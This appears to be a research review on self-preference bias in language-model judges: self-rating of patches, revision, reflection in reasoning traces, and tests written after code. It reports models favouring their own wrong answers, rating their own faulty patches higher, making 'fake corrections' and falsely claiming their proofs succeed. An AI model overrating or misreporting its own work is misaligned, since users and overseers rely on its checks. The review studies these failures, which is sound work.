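| Factual questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 35.5% | 0.3 points | 145 |
| Factual questions | Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4% | 23.3 points | 58 |
| Code | Qwen2.5-72B | 25.8% | 10.3 points | 45 |
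| News summaries | GPT-4 | 47.2% | −22.8 points | 104 |

The news summaries come from one of the two datasets that Panickssery and colleagues used. On both datasets, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave their own inferior summaries a much smaller share of the vote than they gave other models' inferior summaries. If that is right, those judges showed no excess preference for their own inferior summaries that self-recognition could explain. Another model, GPT-5.2, judged which summaries were inferior, so those labels are less reliable than an answer key.

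The remaining bias is substantial and concentrated in larger models, especially the larger Qwen models. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong mathematics answers a share of the vote 20 points higher than it gave other models' wrong answers to the same problems. That figure comes from only 20 questions, because strong models make few errors. On factual questions, the same model's excess was 19.3 points across 50 questions, so the pattern isn't limited to mathematics.

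The baseline may also miss differences between wrong answers. When a strong model fails a problem, a weaker model may fail it more obviously, and a fair judge would give the stronger model's attempt more credit. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the wrong answers that matched the judge's own, and separately with only models of similar ability. The results were consistent but less precise. The researchers also found that a judge was about as uncertain when voting on its own errors as on other models' errors, which supports their view that difficulty explains most of the votes.

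The correction changes which judges look worst, so anyone choosing a judge by the uncorrected figures could easily choose badly. On a set of general instructions, Llama-3.1-8B had the highest bias before the correction (49%) and the second lowest after it (3.2%). On code, Qwen2.5-72B went from third lowest to highest.

The evidence that reasoning reduces self-preference is mixed. Chen and colleagues, who used answer keys, found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, and even less often when they were models trained to reason at length. But when Roytburg and colleagues retested step-by-step reasoning against their baseline, the effect was inconsistent, and the Qwen models' self-preference tended to rise. Pombal and colleagues found a similar rise on IFEval. With reasoning effort set to low, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 92%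 of criteria correctly, up from 84% at its default setting, but its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.56. Raising the effort further made little difference. These findings are compatible because a judge can make fewer mistakes overall while a larger share of the remaining ones favour itself. Reasoning still seems worth using because it improves accuracy, even if it increases the bias.

Roytburg and colleagues' criticism is persuasive about what the earlier experiments measured, but it does not explain the whole effect, because GPT-5's bias remained under a similar control, Pombal and colleagues' comparison on jointly failed tests. The criticism also changes only the explanation for the bad votes. Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong factual answers 65.4% of the vote against correct ones. The experimenters' correction attributes most of that share to difficulty but leaves the votes unchanged,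 so a user who relies on the judge to catch mistakes is no better off.

### What one right answer leaves out

Similarly, a judge that approves every customer list based on email addresses, whoever wrote it, shows no excess preference for its own work under the baseline, but it still approves its own first reading of the task. An excess preference would presumably make the judge even less likely to question that reading.

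In one respect, these experiments are easier for the judge than an ordinary self-check. In the pairwise studies, the judge had the correct answer available each time it voted for its own wrong one. A model checking its own customer list usually has no other list to compare it with. Pombal and colleagues' judges were closer to this situation because they received one output at a time, but they also had precise criteria to apply.

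None of these studies shows that judges favour their own interpretation of an ambiguous request, because a question with one right answer doesn't have two reasonable readings. Some of the wrong answers probably did come from misreading the question, but the studies measure only whether a judge approved a wrong answer, and don't separate misreadings from arithmetic mistakes or gaps in knowledge.

Answer Rank Bias can be calculated without an answer key, so a researcher could use it for ambiguous requests. The score would be positive if each model wrote its answer for one reading of the request and ranked all the answers by that same reading. It would also be positive if each model simply favored its own style. The medical study did not record how the models interpreted the questions, so its results don't distinguish between these two causes.

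In an example from Wataoka and colleagues, a user wrote "Please list the blue items". GPT-3.5 listed some blue things, such as jeans and blueberries. GPT-4 replied that it could not see the user's surroundings, listed blue things that people commonly own, and asked for more context. The human evaluator preferred GPT-3.5's answer, and GPT-4 preferred its own. Wataoka and colleagues attribute GPT-4's choice to its style and policy. But "the blue items" could mean particular objects near the user or blue things in general, and GPT-4 had allowed for the first meaning while GPT-3.5 had assumed the second. GPT-4 may therefore have preferred its answer for its interpretation, for its style and policy, or for both, and we cannot tell which from its vote alone.

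## Experiments that separate style from agreement

A judge that picks its own wrong answer may favour the familiar wording, or it may still hold the belief that produced the answer. Most studies of self-preference don't distinguish these causes, because a model's answer normally reflects both its style and its beliefs. A few experiments separate them, either by changing an answer's wording but not its content, or by telling the judge to grade by a standard that contradicts its beliefs.

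### Long stories with one right answer

Mahbub and Feng used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories and magazine articles that average 4,200 words. One of the stories is Alfred Coppel's science fiction piece "The Starbusters". Feng's *Self-Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* shows two answers to a question about how the story's ship navigated through an alien cosmos. One answer is that the crew calculated the route, and it cites their efforts to plot a course. The other is that they sighted alien stars.

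The text of the story on Project Gutenberg shows which answer is right. The ship's astrogator does not recognise any of the stars, so the captain tells him to plot a course by dead reckoning from gyroscope headings. The crew therefore calculated the route. Suppose the judge wrote the wrong answer, about the stars, and a rival model wrote the right one.

The experiment has four steps:

1. Each model reads the passage, picks one of four options and gives a short reason.
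2. The experimenters pair the answers of two models and keep the pair only if exactly one of them is correct.
3. A judge reads the passage, the question and both answers, and says which answer is correct. It does this twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and the experimenters discard the verdict if it changes.
4. They compare the remaining verdicts with the answer key.

Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-4-Scout, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3 each answered the questions and judged the pairs. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer over the other models' answers 73% of the time, but should have done so only 66% of the time according to the answer key. It must therefore have wrongly chosen its own answer in at least 7 of every 34 pairs that it should have lost, or about a fifth. The weaker models underrated themselves. DeepSeek-V3 was a more accurate judge than Llama-4-Scout overall, but a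 less accurate one when its own answer was wrong.

In a separate prompt, the judges had to say which of the two answers they had written. Among the harmful cases, self-recognition and self-preference correlated at 0.63, so a judge that picked its own wrong answer was much more likely to identify it as its own. But as in Pombal and colleagues' code experiment, a judge may have claimed an answer because it agreed with it, not because it recognised the style.

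### Changing the words but not the answer

Mahbub and Feng next replaced two words of the judge's answer with synonyms. Another model chose the words and avoided any that appeared in the question. In the example, "mentions" might become "notes" and "corresponds" might become "matches", while the claim about the stars stays the same. All five judges then picked their own wrong answers less often.

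The synonyms might have reduced self-preference only by making the answers worse. To check this, the experimenters had each judge compare the altered answers that other models had written, and its preferences changed much less. They also hired 30 people to compare 500 answers before and after the change, who found no difference in quality. Small changes of style therefore affect how a judge treats its own work.

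The effect was modest in four other judges, for which exact figures are available. The last column of the table shows how often each judge recognised its own answers overall, and the other columns cover only pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong.

| Judge | Picks the right answer, original wording | Picks the right answer, two synonyms | Recognises its own answer, original wording |
|---|---|---|---|
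| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% |

After two words were replaced with synonyms, Kimi-K2 still chose its own wrong answer about 68% of the time. Two words are a small part of a model's style, so the full effect of style could be larger. Mistral-Small's results are harder to explain, because it hardly ever identified its own answers when asked, yet it chose its own wrong answers nearly three-quarters of the time and gained the most from the synonyms. The synonyms probably didn't change its ability to recognise itself.

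The same thing happened with some of the programs that Mahbub and Feng restyled without changing what they did. When Llama-3.3-70B compared its own faulty code with working code from GPT-3.5 Turbo, restyling raised its accuracy from 22.7% to 54.5%, although it recognised its own code about equally often (13.6% before restyling and 14.3% after). The sets of programs were small.

Changing the wording can also make a judge less accurate. Across all pairs with one right answer, six of the nine judges became more accurate with the synonyms, but DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points. Presumably it chose its own answers less often even when they were right.

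If style causes the bias, removing the difference in style altogether should reduce it further. Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's words. In the example, the judge would compare its own answer, that the crew sighted alien stars, with its paraphrase of the rival's answer, that they calculated the route.

When the judge paraphrased its rival's answer so that the two styles matched, the bias grew. The judges also became better at telling which answer was theirs, which they could now do only by content. Mahbub and Feng conclude that once the styles match, the judge chooses the answer it agrees with. The result counts against the theory that judges favour predictable text, because a judge should find its own paraphrase more predictable than the rival's original and so vote for it more often.

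One weakness is that a model may poorly paraphrase an argument it disagrees with. The human raters checked the synonyms but not the paraphrases, so weaker versions of the right answer could explain some of the increase.

### Crossing the reasons

A further test sets style against agreement. The judge writes a reason for the rival's option, and the rival writes a reason for the judge's option. The judge then has to choose between an option it rejected, defended in its own words, and the option it first chose, defended in someone else's. For the "Starbusters" question, the four versions look like this:

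| Version | "They calculated the route" (right) | "They sighted alien stars" (judge's choice) | Effect on the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Rival's reason | Judge's reason | Starting point |
| Synonyms | Rival's reason | Judge's reason with two words changed | Smaller |
| Paraphrase | Rival's reason in the judge's words | Judge's reason | Larger |
| Crossed reasons | New reason by the judge | New reason by the rival | Depends on the judge |

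The two weaker judges became less accurate. They kept their original wrong option more often when the rival had argued for it, which Mahbub and Feng attribute to shared belief. The three stronger judges had also originally chosen the wrong option, but they moved towards the right one when they had written the reason for it, so familiar writing seemed to influence them more than agreement did.

But both results would also follow if the judges just picked the better argument. A weak model's rivals are mostly stronger, so they can probably argue for its mistake better than it did. A strong model can likewise argue for the right answer better than its rival did. Mahbub and Feng acknowledge that they did not control for persuasiveness. The paraphrase test is therefore better evidence for an effect of shared belief than the crossed reasons are for an effect of style.

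The story constraints in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* provide evidence against a general effect of agreement. Each model had selected the constraints it rated most useful for a story. Before any adjustment, seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher scores on average than other models' sets, even with authorship hidden. Kimi K2.6 scored its own sets 1.09 points higher on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets highly.

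The researchers then adjusted for the quality of the sets and the severity of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost every set similar scores. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points. It was 0.18 with those two judges included, but there was no significant effect in a statistical model that let the bias differ between judges, even with all ten. So a language model can apparently make a choice and later judge it without favoring it. However, the judges scored qualities such as originality and coherence, and a model might think a set useful without thinking it original.

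### Grading by an answer the judge disbelieves

In ordinary grading, a judge's beliefs and its instructions usually lead to the same verdict. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) made them conflict by replacing the reference answer with a false one. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the correct reference, Shere Khan, was replaced with "Bing Russell", a name from elsewhere in the same dataset. A judge that grades by the reference should now pass an answer of Bing Russell and fail one of Shere Khan.

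Thirteen judges graded both kinds of answer under both references. Accuracy under the false reference is

Accuracy = ½ × (share of matching answers passed + share of true but non-matching answers failed)

On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with the random false ones. The two parts of the score show that GPT-4o was not guessing, even though its overall accuracy looks like chance.

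| Judge | Answers matching the false reference that it passed | True answers that it failed, as the reference required | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 85.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47.1% | 23.1% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 92.7% | 24.0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 91.8% | 95.3% |

Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to judges relying too heavily on their own knowledge. This fits Qwen2.5-72B, which usually passed the true answer even though it contradicted the reference. GPT-4o failed most of both the true answers and the ones that matched the reference, as if an answer had to be true and also match the reference. The small reasoning model mostly accepted an answer that met either standard. All three models were influenced by their own knowledge, but only Qwen2.5-72B mainly used it in place of the reference.

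A further test supports the role of belief. When the experimenters took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and used its wrong answer as the false reference, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. The judges could evidently follow a false reference if they believed it. They also followed false references more readily on facts that change quickly, where a model's own knowledge is presumably less firm.

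Lee and colleagues claim that the problem persists as judges become more capable, but their evidence concerns size. On SciQ, the loss for Qwen2.5 rose from 42.3 points with 7 billion parameters to 57.6 with 72 billion. GPT-5, however, fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% on the same set, and its largest loss on any of the four sets was 2.8 points. Training a model to reason at length also helped Qwen3-30B, whose reasoning version lost 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. It hardly helped the 4-billion-parameter model, which lost 40.0 points with reasoning training and 44.3 without.

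The claim holds for size but not for capability in general. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so there is little reason to treat GPT-4o's result as a limit on current judges. That result is still a warning about older or cheaper judges, which people keep using because they have so much to grade.

Telling GPT-4o to use the reference and ignore its own knowledge cut the loss on SciQ only from 48.7 points to 34.1, and asking it to reason step by step raised the loss to 66.2. The researchers read 50 cases in which this reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference.

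A judge is arguably right to object to "Bing Russell". The experimenters also tried plausible false references, such as "glaciers" where the original said that Iceland consists of a series of volcanoes. With these, GPT-4o lost 22.0 points on SciQ, less than half its earlier loss. Unaltered references can help a judge considerably. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), a method that gives judges a strong reference raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy from 79.4% to 84.6%, and weaker judges gained more.

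### Judges that answer the question first

If no reference is available, the judge can write one. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, had 11 judges answer each question before seeing the candidate answer, then put each judge's own answer into its grading prompt as the reference. The candidate answers came from three other models.

They wanted to know whether a judge grades better on the questions it can answer. A simple correlation would mislead here, because most judges pass too many answers and so do well whenever the candidate happens to be right. Mistral Large 2, for example, marked 22 percentage points more answers correct than really were on MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The researchers therefore used a partial correlation, which removes the influence of the candidate's correctness:

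r(G, J | A) = [r(G, J) − r(G, A) × r(J, A)] ÷ √[(1 − r(G, A)²) × (1 − r(J, A)²)]

*G* records whether the judge answered the question correctly, *J* whether it graded the candidate correctly, and *A* whether the candidate was right. With ordinary step-by-step judging, the correlation was usually below 0.3. When the judge used a reference it had written itself, the correlation rose by about 0.35 on average. For Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU Pro, it rose from 0.28 to 0.57.

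A higher correlation means that the judge's verdicts depend more on its own answers, which helps only if those answers are good. On MMLU Pro, the method beat ordinary judging when the judge could answer more than half of the questions itself, and did worse below that level. The ordinary prompt also told the judge to solve the question first, but the method has the judge write its answer before seeing the candidate answer and then use its own answer as a reference.

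When the judge's answer is wrong, it can fail a correct candidate for not matching. It can also pass a wrong candidate that makes the same mistake. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) gives a simple model of this: a judge without a reference passes a candidate only if it agrees with the answer that the judge would have reached itself. Suppose a judge gets 60% of four-option questions right and spreads its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options. If it grades another model whose mistakes are unrelated to its own, then

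P(pass | candidate is right) = 0.6

P(pass | candidate is wrong) = 0.4 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.13

A right answer is 4.5 times as likely to pass as a wrong one, so the verdict is useful evidence even though the judge is often wrong. If the judge instead grades its own answer and solves the question the same way the second time, every answer passes, right or wrong, and the ratio falls to 1. Real models vary somewhat between attempts, so a second attempt would catch some mistakes. Writing an answer first protects the judge against being led by the candidate answer, but it offers much less protection when the same model wrote the candidate.

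Few people seem to use commit-first judging. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) surveyed eight software frameworks for running judges. In every configuration, the judge received the candidate in the same prompt that asked for its verdict. Nine configurations included an instruction to work out the problem step by step, but the judge could already see the candidate.

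### Agreement about a fact and agreement about a request

Among the influences in these experiments, shared belief most resembles a shared reading. If the model explained the list based on names and addresses in its own words, the list would still include Beth Hale, and a judge that identifies customers by email would still count her as a duplicate, so hiding the author's style would probably not make the judge reconsider its first reading. Having the judge write a reference answer first could make matters worse, because it would match customers by email, approve the list that agreed with its reference, and fail the other list, even though that list is correct on its own reading.

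The comparison with factual beliefs has limits. The claim that the crew sighted alien stars conflicts with the story, and "Bing Russell" conflicts with the book, but neither list of customers conflicts with what the user wrote. A judge might readily give up its reading of "duplicate", as it seems to give up fast-changing facts, once a reference or another message pointed to the other meaning. None of these experiments tests this, because none offers a judge two defensible readings of a request. A direct test would need each customer list in both the judge's style and a rival's, to show whether the judge's votes depend on the style or the interpretation.

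A single verdict in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) comes closer to separating style from agreement. The researchers checked 30 verdicts by Gemini-2.5-Flash, which was grading another model's answers against references, and found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference was based on the assumption that the user wanted to know who played the girl in the 2003 film. The other model interpreted the question as being about the characters' names and explained that they have none. Gemini marked this answer correct despite the reference. The researchers thought this reading much more obvious and found the answer hard to fault, but it would not have helped a user who wanted the actress's name. Ordinary self-preference can't explain the verdict, because Gemini had not written the answer, but agreement about what the question meant could.

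## Self-rating and revision within the same conversation

A model usually checks its own customer list in the same conversation where it made the list, but the judges in the experiments above received their own answers in a new prompt, much as they would have received anyone else's. To test whether having just produced an answer changes how a model rates it, researchers have to keep the answer fixed and vary where it appears or whom the prompt names as its author.

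### The same patch in three places

Khullar and colleagues tested ten models for self-attribution bias. The part of their study with the firmest standard of correctness uses SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues. The model receives an issue and the relevant files, and writes a patch (a proposed change to the code). The researchers picked issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that there would be plenty of faulty patches, and ran the benchmark's tests to see which patches worked. The model then rated each patch for correctness in three settings:

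| Setting | How the model meets the patch | AUROC for GPT-5's patches |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | A user presents it as a proposed patch for the issue | 0.99 |
| Later turn | It is the model's previous message, and the user asks for a rating | 0.92 |
| Same turn | The model writes it and rates it in one response | 0.89 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half:

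AUROC = P(working patch rated higher) + ½ × P(equal ratings)

Random ratings would score 0.5, and ratings that always put working patches above failing ones would score 1. Out of 100 pairs of one working and one failing patch, GPT-5 would order about one wrongly in a fresh conversation, eight in a later turn and 11 in the same turn.

The AUROC fell because GPT-5 raised its ratings of faulty patches more than its ratings of working ones, which makes the faulty patches harder to catch. If every rating had gone up by the same amount, the order of the patches and the AUROC would have stayed the same. The larger increase for faulty patches may come partly from the scale, since a patch already rated 9 can gain only one point.

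The position of the patch doesn't explain the effect by itself. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in both the later-turn and same-turn settings. Across pairs of models, ratings rose most when the model had written the patch it was rating. A developer who tests a self-check on stored patches from other models could therefore easily overestimate how well it will work in use. Seven of the ten models rated ethical essays they had not written more harshly, on average, when the conversation presented the essays as their own.

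Ratings of security risk and of risky actions with tools also tended to shift in the model's favour. In one of these tests, having Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before rating did not consistently reduce the bias. All the tasks were short, so we don't know how large the effect is after the hundreds of steps a coding agent may take.

### Telling the judge who wrote it

Khullar and colleagues also tested whether a statement of authorship is enough to cause the bias. They showed models insecure patches in a fresh conversation and told each model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about authorship. Each model's average ratings typically differed by less than half a point out of 10 across these conditions, a much smaller difference than when the patch was the model's own earlier message.

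*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* seems to contradict this. In its second experiment, the ten judges scored sets of story constraints labelled either "your own selection" or as the work of another language model. The researchers paired a set each judge had selected with another model's set that the judge had scored about equally without labels. Each set appeared under both labels, so half the labels were false. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on a 1-to-7 scale compared with the "other" label, and it made no difference who had really made the selection.

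Six judges scored sets higher when they were labelled "own" than when they were unlabelled, and lower when they were labelled "other". For Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, only the increase under "own" was reliable, and for GPT-5.5, only the decrease under "other" was. Llama 4 Maverick scored sets lower under both labels, but more so under "other".

The two results are closer than they look. A shift of 0.43 on a scale that spans six points equals about 0.7 on one that spans ten, only slightly more than the differences Khullar and colleagues considered small. When the label study repeated its test on research proposals, the overall score rose by only 0.2 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the feasibility score fell slightly. Judging the originality of story ideas also depends more on taste than judging whether a patch is insecure, which probably leaves more room for a label to sway the judge.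 The label study never put a selection in the judge's own earlier turn, so it did not test the setting in which Khullar and colleagues found the large effect. Together, the results suggest that a label has a small effect that depends on the task, and that having written the output earlier in the conversation has a larger one.

Telling a model that it wrote something can affect how it responds to an argument more than how it rates an answer. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions they had already answered correctly, along with an argument for a wrong option. Each model had written the argument itself, on instruction, in another session. The seven models abandoned the right answer 48.7% of the time on average, and 55.7% of the time when the prompt added that the model had produced this reasoning when asked the same question earlier.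 The increase ranged from half a percentage point for Llama-3.1-8B, which almost always abandoned the right answer even without the label, to 18.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B. The study did not test crediting the argument to another model, so some of the increase may come from learning that anyone had reached that answer before.

A model's tendency to keep its earlier answer can disappear when the prompt attributes that answer to another model. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let it change its answer, often after advice from a fictitious second model. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first choice was hidden, but only 13.1% when the choice was visible. Some change is expected when the answer is hidden, because an unsure model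 may choose differently the second time. But when the prompt said that the visible answer came from another model, Gemma changed it 33.2% of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden.

Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two numbers was even and put a wrong answer in its earlier turn. Gemma changed that answer 74.5% of the time, so it was not simply copying its earlier turn and could correct an obvious mistake there. The first reading of an ambiguous request contains no obvious mistake, so a model would presumably favor it, as Gemma did with its earlier answers about latitudes.

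### Reviewing in a fresh conversation

The obvious remedy is to move the check to a new conversation, and for ratings of code the evidence in its favour is good. It is weaker for finding errors. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, used 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors, and had the same model review them in four ways. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of reported problems that match a planted error) and recall (the share of planted errors reported):

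F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Review | What the reviewer sees | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | The output only | 28.6% |
| Same conversation | The full history | 27.1% |
| Fresh conversation with the request | The original request and the output | 23.8% |
| Same conversation, second review | The full history and the first review | 21.7% |

Only the difference between the top and bottom rows is statistically reliable. An earlier version of the paper reported a clear advantage over a single review in the same conversation, but that advantage disappeared when Song excluded a run whose records could not be verified. The fresh reviews were in English and the others in Korean, which may also have affected the results.

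Song's small difference is compatible with the large one for GPT-5's patches. The errors in Song's study were planted, so the reviewer was not judging its own choices, and Khullar and colleagues found that the bias is strongest when the model actually wrote what it is rating.

The reviewer with the highest score was given neither the conversation nor the request. Such a reviewer can catch a factual mistake in a tutorial, but one given only the three remaining rows of the customer list could not detect that Beth Hale had been on it. It would need the original rows and the request.

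Starting a fresh conversation doesn't change the model's habits of reasoning. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for writing mathematical proofs, reports that a model tended to accept its own flawed proofs when it wrote and verified them in one session. Using separate calls to the same model removed the shared history, but the verifier still often missed subtle flaws. Training may help. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports that a proof-writing model tended to claim success when it assessed its proof in the same response, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The developers then trained it to write an assessment after each proof, and rewarded it for admitting errors rather than falsely claiming to be correct.

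### Revising an answer or producing another one

Models are often asked to improve their own answers, which requires them to notice what is wrong and find something better. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave people and five models the same questions twice, the second time with an earlier answer that they could keep or change. One task was to pick which of four explanations lay behind a given answer to a mathematics problem. People's average accuracy rose from 83.0% to 88.0%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 82.9% to 81.5%.

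On the second task, guessing the score out of 10 that a film reviewer had given, people improved and all five models got worse. This comparison is less even, because people started with larger errors than the models and had more room to improve. Even after revising, people's average error was larger than GPT-4o's initial error.

To see whether the models were really revising, Tao and colleagues compared the second answers with new answers that the same models gave without seeing their first ones. On the mathematics task, there was no reliable difference for four of the five models. GPT-4o, for instance, scored 79.2% when revising and 79.4% when starting again. The researchers conclude that the models were producing another answer instead of correcting the first. They express the effect of revision as an information gain in bits, which for a question with one right answer comes to

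Δ*I* = log₂(*p*₂ ÷ *p*₁)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of repeated runs that give the right answer before and after revision. A model that went from 40% to 80% would gain one bit. On the mathematics task the gain was close to zero, and on the film reviews it was clearly negative. As Tao and colleagues acknowledge, this restates the change in accuracy and is not separate evidence.

They also argue that a model cannot reduce its uncertainty by revising without outside information. That seems too strong as a general rule, since a second pass can turn up something the model missed. On a third task, about the order of events, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better when it was given its earlier answer than when it started again (54.8% against 53.0%).

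The models could recognize some of their mistakes. On the mathematics task, they changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, but many of the replacements were also wrong. When told in the prompt that an answer was wrong, DeepSeek-R1 chose the right one 41.3% of the time and Claude 37.2%, compared with 33.3% for guessing among the three remaining options. Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B did so only about 17% of the time.

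Self-attribution can't easily explain these failures, because the prompt described the earlier answer as another annotator's even when it was the model's own. The instruction to agree or disagree may also have encouraged needless changes. With a more neutral prompt that called for a change only if the model found a specific error, the models revised the film scores much less often, and the scores worsened less. Newer models did not reverse the pattern on the mathematics task, where GPT-5.2's score fell from 84.2% to 83.1%.

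### Second thoughts in reasoning traces

Reasoning models often check an answer in the long working that precedes their final response. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied this working in eight reasoning models solving mathematics problems. They had another model mark each point where a possible answer appeared, and counted everything after the first such point as reflection. More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the answer already reached, whether right or wrong, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one.

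Many of the first answers were already right, so the 2% is not the chance that reflection will fix a mistake. The effect on accuracy is more informative. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, but most of the final accuracy came from the first answers.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, studied the further solutions a model works out after its first. Their published percentages leave out cases in which both the first and the later solutions were right. The figures imply, when recalculated for only the cases where the first solution was wrong, that later solutions corrected it between about 1% and 8% of the time, depending on the model and the benchmark. Later solutions were also more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. For Qwen3-32B on competition mathematics, 13.0% of the published cases went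 from right to wrong and 7.1% from wrong to right.

Whether checking helps depends on the kind of check. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, found that the checks DeepSeek-R1 made after giving an answer corrected only five wrong answers, all by changing the format. QwQ's checks corrected none and made three right answers wrong. Most of the checks only went over the earlier reasoning.

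The researchers then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct itself and cut off its reasoning just after the first wrong answer. They prompted the model, with examples, to identify what had caused the error, consider what would have followed from a different choice, and adjust its strategy. It then corrected 43 of the 62 answers. All 62 were known to be wrong, so we can't tell how often the same prompts would lead a model to abandon a right answer. Still, the prompts worked much better than the models' own checks, which suggests that the models were able to find many of these errors but didn't use that ability. A newer model, MiniMax-M2, was better at monitoring itself without such help.

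Asking a model what would have followed from a different choice is close to asking it for another reading of the request. For the customer list, the prompt might be "What else could 'duplicate' mean, and who would be on the list then?" Chen, Wu and colleagues did not test their prompts on ambiguous requests, but the prompts seem more promising than simply telling the model to check again.

### New answers that follow the old reading

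A changed answer does not show that the model has reconsidered what led to the old one. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents, not 10. The questions had to be new, clear and not too difficult. When a question broke a rule, the model explained what had gone wrong, wrote itself some advice and tried again.

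The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. But of the 567 new attempts that failed, 484 (85%) failed in the same category as before. Some of these repeats would happen by chance, because there were only a few categories. Even so, the models often replaced the whole question but kept the same kind of fault.

Jiang and colleagues observed something similar within a model's reasoning. They inserted a message saying that there was an error early in the working. The model properly corrected the error 67.1% of the time when it was still on its first solution. During later solutions, its most common response (64.2%) was what the researchers call a fake correction, in which the model edits the text but keeps the same faulty logic.

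The customer list could change in the same way. On a second look, the model might keep the last row for each email address instead of the first and return rows 1, 2 and 5 instead of 1, 2 and 3. A study that compared the two lists would record a revision, but Beth Hale would still be missing because the model would still be identifying customers by email. Conversely, a model might seriously consider matching people by name and address, decide that email addresses are the more likely meaning, and return the same list. The study would count this as mere confirmation.

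## Code, tests and reviews by the same model

A program has to do something definite with every row of data, so writing code commits a model to a reading. Suppose the model turns its first reading of the customer list into a function. It then tests the function on the rows for Tom and Beth Hale, who share an email address:

```python
def remove_duplicates(customers):
    return customers.drop_duplicates(subset="email")

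def test_shared_email():
    result = remove_duplicates(tom_and_beth)
    assert list(result["name"]) == ["Tom Hale"]
```

The function keeps the first row for each email address, so it returns only Tom's row and the test passes. The last line is the *test oracle*, the part of a test that defines the expected result. A user who wanted one row per person would have written `["Tom Hale", "Beth Hale"]` there, and the function would have failed the test. The input is well chosen because the two readings give different results on it. But the oracle comes from the same reading as the code, so the test cannot reveal that Beth Hale should have stayed on the list.

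### Tests written before and after the code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, examined whether seeing a faulty program makes a model write worse tests for it. They tested two small OpenAI models (GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini), Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on tasks from three programming benchmarks (HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench). Each model wrote ten solutions per task, and the researchers kept programs that ran but gave wrong outputs, dropping any that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests. For each task they then chose the program that failed the fewest tests, so the faults were fairly hard to find.

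The models wrote tests from the task description alone, from the description and the faulty program together, or from the program alone. Tests based only on the description detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the code. Adding the program to the description lowered detection for all five models, by 9 to 18 percentage points. Tests based on both detected only 1.9 points more on average than tests based on the program alone, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model.

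The researchers distinguish between triggering a fault and detecting it. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program behave differently from the correct one. To detect the fault, the test must also fail on the faulty program and pass on the correct one, which requires the right oracle. If the user wanted one row per person, matching by email is the fault, and three possible tests compare as follows:

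| Input | Expected result | Triggers the fault | Detects the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Hale and Ana Ruiz, who share nothing | Both rows | No | No |
| Tom and Beth Hale | Tom only | Yes | No |
| Tom and Beth Hale | Both rows | Yes | Yes |

Tests based only on the description had the highest detection rates but often the lowest triggering rates. When the models had seen the code, their tests often reached the faulty behaviour at a higher rate but were less likely to state the right result for it. Neither the number of tests nor the share of the code they ran explains the gap.

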